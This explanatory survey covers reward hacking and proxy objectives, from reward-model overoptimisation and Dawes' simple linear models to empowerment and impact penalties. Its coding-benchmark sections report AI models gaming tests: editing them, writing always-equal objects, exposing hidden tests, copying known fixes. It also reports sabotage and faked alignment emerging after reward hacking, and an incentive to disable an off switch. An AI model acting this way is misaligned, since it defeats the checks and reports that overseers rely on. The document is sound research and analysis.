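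Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew very slowly, roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

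For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well, but curves in M or √M fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues also use a simplified model to derive a rule that the permitted divergence from the original system should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They haven't tested their results with human judgements or full reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback as the system changes can slow the decline, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

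### More capable systems under a fixed measure

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the measures fixed and varied the systems' abilities. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right features the wrong weights, some replaced one feature with another, and some covered only part of the road network. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also tried longer training, more precise actions and better observations.

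True reward fell with greater capability under five of the nine proxy rewards. In four of these cases it fell abruptly, as the system's behaviour changed once the network reached a certain size. In one example, where cars were joining a motorway, the true aim was to reduce average journey time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road.

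Stopping a car on the slip road scored well because the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car join would slow everyone to 28. If the extra car merges, the average speed is 28. If it stops completely, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6. The second outcome scores higher, even though the driver on the slip road never reaches their destination.

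These are faults in the measure, since the larger networks did what they were rewarded for. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even for the trained systems, so checking the correlation would have been falsely reassuring. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

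The count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including $1,350 for each emergency visit. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, so the researchers counted this as a failure, though a patient with good insurance might well prefer that result.

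Later work has found mixed evidence that more capable systems exploit a measure more. The larger language model in Gao and colleagues' experiment didn't overoptimise more than the smaller one, but they compared only two sizes, too few to rule out a threshold. Studies of programming have also produced conflicting results.

### Passing tests without writing good software

A unit test is a short program that checks one part of a larger one, such as whether a function that identifies prime numbers returns true for 7. Unit tests run quickly and need no human judgement, so developers use them to reward models in training and to compare finished models. But tests are an incomplete stand-in for software quality, because they miss cases that nobody thought of and usually don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

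A model can pass tests dishonestly by changing the tests, or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the first behaviour test-oracle tampering and the second visible-test overfitting.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often models cheat on tests. They altered tests to contradict the task description, for instance by changing a correct answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the description over the tests and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

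OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks built from real software projects when a false test replaced the correct one. When the tasks included both tests, which contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of shorter programming puzzles with a single altered answer.

The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote an object that evaluated as equal to anything compared with it. Others wrote a function that counted how often a test had called it and returned a different answer the second time, which let it pass two tests that required different answers for the same input.

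Zhong and colleagues made the tests faulty on purpose, but they also told the models clearly what to do when the tests and the description conflicted. Passing the faulty tests is therefore evidence of something the models had learned. How often they cheated depended on the wording of the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, but that request does not fully explain the cheating, because rates were still above 85 per cent for both GPT-5 and o3 with a prompt that left it out.

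Letting the models stop and ask for human intervention also reduced cheating. On the software tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. These results suggest that the models had learned to get a pass when they had no other way to finish, rather than to prefer cheating whenever possible.

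*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used larger tasks, ranging from a program that reads data files to a complete operating system. The models could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The models passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. With Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests.

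The largest gaps grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More attempts at a task didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A programmer who tests two features separately and, by honest mistake, misses a problem in combining them would produce the same gap. The study clearly shows a fault in the measure, since passing the visible tests was poor evidence that the program worked. Some cases do look like deliberate exploitation. One model that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, instead produced 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

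The difference between impossible and possible tasks also helps explain why the two studies' results on capability differ. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. A stronger model may be better at both finding exploits and writing programs that work, so it can cheat more often on ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks and still have a smaller gap on SpecBench's possible ones.

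In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested looked for a ready-made answer to hard programming problems, even though none was available. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answers had leaked.

### What else a model learns when it cheats

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, investigates whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests carries the habit into other behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in artificial training documents, and then trained it on real programming tasks with tests it could exploit.

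The model learned to cheat on the tests, as the researchers expected. It also began to attempt sabotage, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

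The cheating began with a fault in the measure, because the tests rewarded it. Passing the tests didn't require sabotage, so the fault there was in what the model learned. The effect of the changed instructions suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends on how it interprets the rewarded behaviour. If it has permission to exploit a test, it won't necessarily learn that it is a system that breaks rules.

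The researchers supplied information about cheating, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same two methods of supplying the information, but with smaller models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It treats the artificial documents as a stand-in for what a system might learn about its test environment earlier in training. That is plausible for models trained on large amounts of text from the internet, where people openly discuss such exploits.

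### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also fail a program that works. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 Python tasks in which models must fix problems in real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it, partly because models had increasingly seen its contents in training.

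OpenAI had also examined 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. According to Useful Machines, a website that summarised the audit, 59.4 per cent of them had serious problems in the tests or the task description, and some tests rejected correct programs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because a model is likely to fail a task whose tests reject correct programs.

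OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A few months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some were too strict, too vague or misleading, because they came from real projects whose developers hadn't written them as tests for AI.

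Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts messages by date, and the hidden test calls it "order_messages", a name that appears nowhere in the description. The test would fail a programmer who wrote a perfect function under another name but pass a model that found and copied the original developers' solution. A measure that scores good options too low does harm when no other good option remains, and this test rejects nearly every good option except a copy. Training on such tasks would reward models for finding the answer instead of working it out.

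The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions. When Cursor closed off the histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

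The score fell much less than the amount of copying might suggest. Solutions that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score (63 per cent of 87.1), so the score would have dropped to about 32 per cent if the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself. It apparently could solve roughly three-quarters of them without the answer, but looked it up anyway. The copying therefore reflects the model's habits as well as its abilities, whereas OpenAI's audits concern only faults in the measure.

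### Scoring a model that cheats

Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got very different results depending on how it scored cheating.

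| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, though it notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate.

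None of the three treatments solves the problem. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but the results from SWE-bench Pro suggest that it often could have. Counting it as a success equates finding the answer with doing the work. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

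METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. The test environments had weaknesses, and the model exploited them in ways the tasks didn't allow. Repairing the environments would make the next measurement more reliable, but it wouldn't by itself remove the model's tendency to look for new weaknesses.

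This tendency can do harm outside a benchmark. METR found in August 2026 that agents' interest in how a scorer worked had contributed to a real break-in the previous month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation.

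## When a simple function tracks a complex value well

Simple formulas have a good record at prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in graduate school better than experts did. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that a formula can beat experts even when its weights aren't fitted to data.

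### Equal weights against experts

A linear model is a weighted sum of features. Dawes calls it proper if the weights are chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, for instance by regression, and improper if they are set any other way, such as by making them all equal. The features must first be on a common scale, because adding a raw exam score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 would make the grades almost irrelevant.

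Dawes compared the methods on five tasks. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. In two others, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten facts about each. The fourth used an admissions committee's ratings to predict how professors would rate the students a few years later. In the last, an artificial task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

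| Task | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

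Equal weights beat the judges in every task, though the judges were professionals in only two of them, and the committee's figure of 0.19 is based on 23 students. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in every task except the psychiatric one. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per feature to do better than equal weights. The psychiatric task had 861 patients, or about 78 per feature, while the study of grades had nine students per feature.

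Experts were still needed to choose the features and to know whether each one counted for or against the outcome. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at identifying the relevant information but bad at combining it.

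He also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. His example is "professional self-actualization", which a graduate school would like its students to achieve but couldn't assess until 20 years after they left. People who design proxies for human values are usually in this position, where no study can confirm that the formula works.

### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose true value is X + 2Y, but a designer swaps the weights and uses 2X + Y. If X and Y have equal variance and correlation r, the correlation between the proxy and true value is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

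| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between proxy and true value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

When the features rise and fall together, a case that scores well under one set of weights usually scores well under another. Giving a feature's weight the wrong sign is a much worse error than getting its size wrong. For example, if true value is X + 2Y and the two features are uncorrelated with equal variance, X − 2Y has a correlation of −0.6 with true value.

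Adding features together also reduces noise. If a measure equals true value plus an independent error that varies just as much, its correlation with true value is 0.71. The average of ten such measures has a correlation of 0.95, because the errors partly cancel. A formula that put nearly all the weight on one measure would lose this benefit.

### Bias and variance

*Model complexity*, a chapter of teaching notes, attributes much of the success of equal weights to the tradeoff between bias and variance. Bias is the error a function makes because it is too simple to match the truth. Variance is the error from fitting a limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a different function.

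The following numbers are invented as an illustration. True value is a weighted sum of ten independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1. Five have a weight of 0.5 and five have a weight of 1.5. A person who judges a case reports its true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. One designer ignores the judgements and gives every feature a weight of 1. Another fits the weights to n judgements by regression. Their average squared errors on new cases are:

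equal weights: 10 × 0.5² = 2.5

fitted weights: 3² × 10 / (n − 11)

| Number of judgements | Error with equal weights | Error with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| 47 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 111 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The error with equal weights is all bias, so more judgements don't reduce it. With fitted weights, the error is all variance, because the regression fits noise in the judgements along with what the judges value. With 21 judgements, it fits much of that noise. A more flexible function fits even more, so if the second designer added 45 irrelevant features, the error with 111 judgements would rise from 0.9 to 9.

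A designer can also combine the two approaches by averaging the equal and fitted weights. With 47 judgements, this gives an error of 1.25, half that of either set alone. Training a reward model from a language model is loosely similar, since it starts with what the language model has learned and adjusts it to fit the judgements. Gao and colleagues found that this still takes thousands of judgements.

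Researchers disagree about how often equal weights beat regression in practice. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran large prediction contests on real and synthetic data and concluded that social scientists should nearly always weight features equally or by each feature's own correlation with the outcome. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly replicated their work with simulations restricted to conditions he considered realistic. He recommends keeping ordinary regression unless the researcher already knows a great deal about how the features and the outcome are related. The case for simplicity is therefore strong when judgements are scarce and noisy, but weakens as more are collected.

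### From prediction to optimisation

The students and patients in Dawes's studies were not created to score well on his formula. A university that admits its highest-scoring applicants applies some optimisation pressure, but it chooses from people who already exist. A machine that can construct its own options will produce options that no study included.

Even choosing from existing options changes the correlations between features. Dawes mentions that features tend to be negatively correlated among students who have been through selection. An applicant with poor grades gets in only if her exam scores are high, so among those admitted, high scores often accompany poor grades. An optimiser takes this further, because the best available options lie on the Pareto frontier, where one feature can rise only if another falls. These negative correlations make the choice of weights matter.

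The ellipses show that a formula can predict value almost perfectly and still be a poor target. An ellipse's true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, shape and greyness. Every term is an interaction, yet the sum i + j + k had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value. That is about what one would expect if the three numbers ranged evenly from 1 to 7, because the interactions change little when no number gets near zero. But if a machine could choose any three numbers that add up to 12, the sum would not distinguish (4, 4, 4), which has a true value of 48, from (12, 0, 0), which has a true value of 0.

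Dawes also predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. Among 42 couples in one study, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. The difference predicts happiness well, but a marriage counsellor who tried to maximise it might forbid arguments, and the couple would keep their grievances to themselves.

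Equal weights can still be a safe way to choose among a few options that people have examined. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet, and policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each of the three criteria and gave the ratings equal weight. The chosen bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury. Only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, so any sensible weights would have led to one of them.

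### Adding several measures

Designers often combine several simple measures, hoping that each will make up for the others' flaws. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Suppose a clinic has three plans, each scored on safety and on the number of patients treated, where 0 means no change.

| Plan | Safety | Patients treated | Plain sum | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.77 |
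| B | −2 | 10 | 8 | −3.99 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 | −0.11 |

B scores best on a plain sum of the measures. Independent errors in the measures tend to cancel in the sum, which is also easy to compute and check. But a large enough gain on one measure makes up for any loss on another, so if a machine finds a way to inflate one measure without limit, the others no longer constrain it.

### A soft minimum

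A strict minimum would score each plan by its worst measure and ignore the rest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose a compromise that still counts every measure but gives extra weight to losses. Their most successful version transforms each score x before adding:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

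f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

This gives the last column of the table and chooses plan A. To make up for its safety score of −2, plan B would have to score nearly 600 for patients treated. The rule also limits the reward for exploiting a faulty measure, since inflating a score from 3 to 1,000 adds only about 5.5 to the total. Smith and colleagues suggest that this limit may reduce the harm described by Goodhart's law. But the rule can't help if the inflated measure hides a loss, for instance if the safety measure gives an unsafe plan a score of 3.

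The experiment tested several such functions in four small grid worlds, each with one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. In one world, where an agent delivered bottles and could drop and break them, the version above averaged 5.57 during training, compared with 2.55 for an existing method that first brings the side-effect measure up to a threshold and then pursues the task. No method was clearly best across all four worlds, and after training they performed about equally well. The experiment didn't include a plain sum or a faulty measure, so it provides little evidence about proxy failure.

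The function is also sensitive to units. Rescaling a score from −2 to −20 raises the penalty from about 6 to about 485 million. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect reward by 100 in the world with breakable bottles, their best method fell to −4.33, below the threshold method's −0.21.

Penalising losses heavily can also paralyse a machine. Suppose it has 30 measures and each action has an independent 10 per cent chance of worsening any one of them. About 96 per cent of actions would worsen at least one measure, so with a heavy enough penalty the machine would usually do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the machine should ask a person for help when the soft minimum rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists.

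### A strict order of priorities

If safety has absolute priority, the clinic chooses plan C, even though it treats fewer patients than before. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this kind of rule to five measures. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task.

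He implements the order as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. Call the weights on truth, side effects and the task α₃, α₄ and α₅, and suppose the task reward always lies between −B and B. A lie changes the truth score from 1 to −1, which costs 2α₃. The most it could gain on the two lower measures is α₄ + 2Bα₅. Nayebi therefore requires:

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

No task reward is then large enough to make a lie worthwhile. Similar conditions apply to the other weights. He proves that, in a single-decision game, an agent that maximises this sum proposes its action and waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and then does the task as well as it can.

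The protection is strong but narrow. The agent may still gain by causing a side effect whose penalty is smaller than 2Bα₅/α₄, because a weighted sum can't give absolute priority to arbitrarily small penalties. The truth measure gives the highest score to an agent that says nothing, or that misleads people with literally true sentences. Waiting for approval before every action uses up the human time that proxies are meant to save. Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that they always switch the agent off when they expect its action to be worse than shutting down.

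His extension to many decisions is much weaker. It requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ, which is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Substituting his definitions shows that the margins can be large enough only if γ is below 0.1, so the agent can hardly plan ahead. Even at 0.1, his bound on the probability of failure over ten decisions multiplies the error in the learned measures by about 1.1 billion. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about agents that carry out long tasks, although the ordering may still be useful to them.

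Nayebi acknowledges that people must still learn accurate measures for each priority, and that the risk of reward hacking then depends on how good those measures are. Ranking the priorities strictly makes errors in the top measures especially harmful, because no amount of evidence from a lower measure can outweigh them. Neth makes the related point that a set of proxies can still leave out whatever nobody can measure.

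### Conditions for trusting a simple proxy

A simple proxy deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets:

- It includes every feature whose loss would be serious, or the system has no power to change the features it leaves out.
- People know which direction of each feature is better, and the answer doesn't depend on the other features.
- The features rise and fall together among the options the system will actually choose from, as well as in the population at large.
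- The measures have independent errors, and the system can't influence how anyone takes the measurements.
- Human judgements are too few or too noisy to fit a more flexible function reliably.
- The options resemble ones on which people have already compared the proxy with their own considered judgement.
- The system selects mildly, from a limited set of options, and the worst of them would be tolerable.
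- Someone can notice when true value starts to fall, and can stop the system before the loss becomes serious or permanent.

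## Human options and power as a general-purpose objective

A nurse, a sculptor and a mountaineer may want very different things, but all three would be worse off locked in a small room. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a machine should protect or increase people's ability to get what they want, without knowing what that is. This objective could be simple to describe even if human values are complex. It would be a proxy correlated with those values, since people with more options usually get more of what they value, but more options don't guarantee a good outcome.

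### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of how much an agent, such as an animal or a robot, can influence what it perceives. They call it *empowerment*. For a person, it is the largest amount of information that her next n actions can carry about the resulting state:

empowerment = maximum of I(actions; resulting state)

I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that someone who saw the result would learn about the actions. It depends on how often the person takes each sequence of actions, and the definition uses the frequencies that make it largest. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why this matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same result. If the agent takes all the actions equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If it takes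 the remaining action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is right for a choice between two results.

When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a person on a large grid can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring squares at each step, and we look two steps ahead.

| Starting place | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
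|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that cleared a way out of the corner to the open floor would raise the person's empowerment by 1.1 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. Over five steps, an agent far from the box has an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the result now includes the box's final position. An agent that can't perceive the box gains nothing from it. Klyubin and colleagues consider it a strength that empowerment is higher near the box even though the formula has no term for boxes. But the formula counts the box's positions whether or not the agent has any use for them.

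Empowerment was proposed as a general principle behind the behaviour of living things, summarised as keeping one's options open. Death fits this principle well, because every action would have the same result for a dead animal, so its empowerment is zero.

### Assisting people without guessing their goals

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used the measure to train assistants. They added a multiple of the human's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. In their first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

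| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
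| Maximises a cheaper substitute | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but was slower, because it cleared routes that the person didn't need.

The substitute that takes less computation is the variance of the states that a simulation reaches by random actions. Du and colleagues used it in a study in which people piloted a simulated spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and more landings succeeded, though a method that was given the landing site did at least as well. Later work has concentrated on larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to maximise the influence of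 a person's actions on future states, using an approximation that can handle many more variables than a grid has.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the much broader claim that, over a long enough period, a machine that increases your empowerment should do nearly the same things as one that knows your goals. He argues that whatever your values are, you would probably like more wealth, health and power, at least as options, because an agent with almost any long-term goal does well to begin by acquiring the means to pursue it. The "almost" in the title refers to short-term pleasures. Spending $100 on a good meal leaves you with fewer options afterwards, so a machine that maximised only your empowerment would never recommend it. Cannell thinks the short-term part of what people want is much easier to model than the long-term part.

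The argument gives people a reason to acquire means early, but it doesn't settle when they should use them. A woman whose savings grow by 5 per cent a year will always have more options next year if she spends nothing this year. She has to spend the money at some point, and when she spends it and on what depend on what she values.

### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

Instead of increasing options, a designer might settle for a machine that does its task without destroying them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, assume that the designer's reward is probably wrong and that someone will correct it later. The correction will come too late if the machine has already broken something irreplaceable. They therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could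 pursue them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Q(action) is the total future reward the agent could get on an auxiliary goal if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q(nothing) is the same total if it did nothing for one step. The scale is the sum of the Q(nothing) values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

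Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, with Q(nothing) values of 10 and 6. Walking through a shelf of vases would change these values to 4 and 7, giving a penalty of 6 + 1 = 7. With λ at 0.67, the agent would lose 0.67 × 7/16 = 0.29 from a task worth 1. A detour around the shelf delays the reward slightly but changes neither value, so the agent takes the detour without being told that vases matter.

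The formula penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent expects its owners to switch it off, disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. The formula compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. If it instead compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since that would restore the world to what it would have been without the agent.

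Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could do something harmful that its reward didn't mention, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or bumping into a person. They normally used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve most others. This correlation is also why the method might protect a correct goal that nobody has written down.

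A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so if it did nothing on the first, it could still act on the second. The formula therefore counted disabling the switch as a gain of only 1 on a goal for which being active instead of shut down was worth 250. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps ahead so that the penalty covers the delayed effect.

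The penalty's strength, λ, is also hard to set. Finishing the task ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and a task worth 1 was worth only 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ during use, with a statistical method that gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

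A deeper limitation is that the penalty measures the agent's abilities, not people's. The two often decrease together, since nobody can use a smashed vase. But a robot with its own key could lock the residents of a house indoors and keep almost all of its own options.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's abilities directly. They ask how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals if she tried. The machine needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including their mistakes, but it doesn't try to find out which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive similar formulas from explicit axioms. Without the logarithms that convert the results to bits, the formulas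 are:

effective number of goals for one person: N = p₁^ζ + p₂^ζ + …

shortfall of power at one moment: D = 1/N₁^ξ + 1/N₂^ξ + …

long-term shortfall = average over possible futures of (D₀^η + γD₁^η + γ²D₂^η + …)^ρ

Each p is the chance of achieving one goal, with less credit for goals that take longer. Each N in the second line belongs to a different person, and D₀, D₁ and so on are the shortfalls at successive moments. The machine tries to keep the long-term shortfall small. The designer makes an ethical choice in setting each symbol that is left to them.

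| Parameter | What a larger value does |
|---|---|
| ζ | Favours a few reliable options over many uncertain ones |
| ξ | Gives more protection to the people with the least power |
| η | Favours power that stays even over time |
| γ | Gives more weight to power in the distant future |
| ρ | Favours certainty about how much power people will have |

For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives an N of 2. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, offers four outcomes, each with a chance of ½ if that toss is chosen. With ζ at 1, this also gives an N of 4 × ½ = 2. With ζ at 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, it gives 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as having no choice.

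They set ξ to 1 in 2025 so that the machine couldn't justify taking away a person's last choice between two options. If two people have two options each, D is ½ + ½ = 1. Reducing one person to a single option makes D more than 1 however many options the other receives. But this protection disappears with a third person. If all three start with two options, D is 1.5, and cutting one person to a single option while giving the other two five each reduces it to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Their 2026 paper shows that when everyone starts with two options, ξ protects a person's last choice against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting it against gains to a million people would need a ξ of about 20. At that value, one person with two options contributes as much to D as about 3,300 people with three, so the machine would almost always serve the least powerful first. Some philosophers would welcome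 that, and others would think it extreme.

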